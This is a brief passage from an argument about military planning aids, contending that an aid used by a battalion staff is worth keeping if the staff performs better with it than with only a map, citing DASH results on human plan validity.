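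The objection is also weaker than it looks because an aid doesn't have to be nearly perfect to be useful. In DASH, the Air Force judged fewer than half of the human plans valid. Requiring a failure rate below 1% before a unit may use an aid would be strange if the staff fails far more often without one. For most planning work, it is more useful to compare a staff using a cut-off aid with the same staff using only a map. If the staff does better with only the map, the battalion should put the aid away as soon as the link fails.
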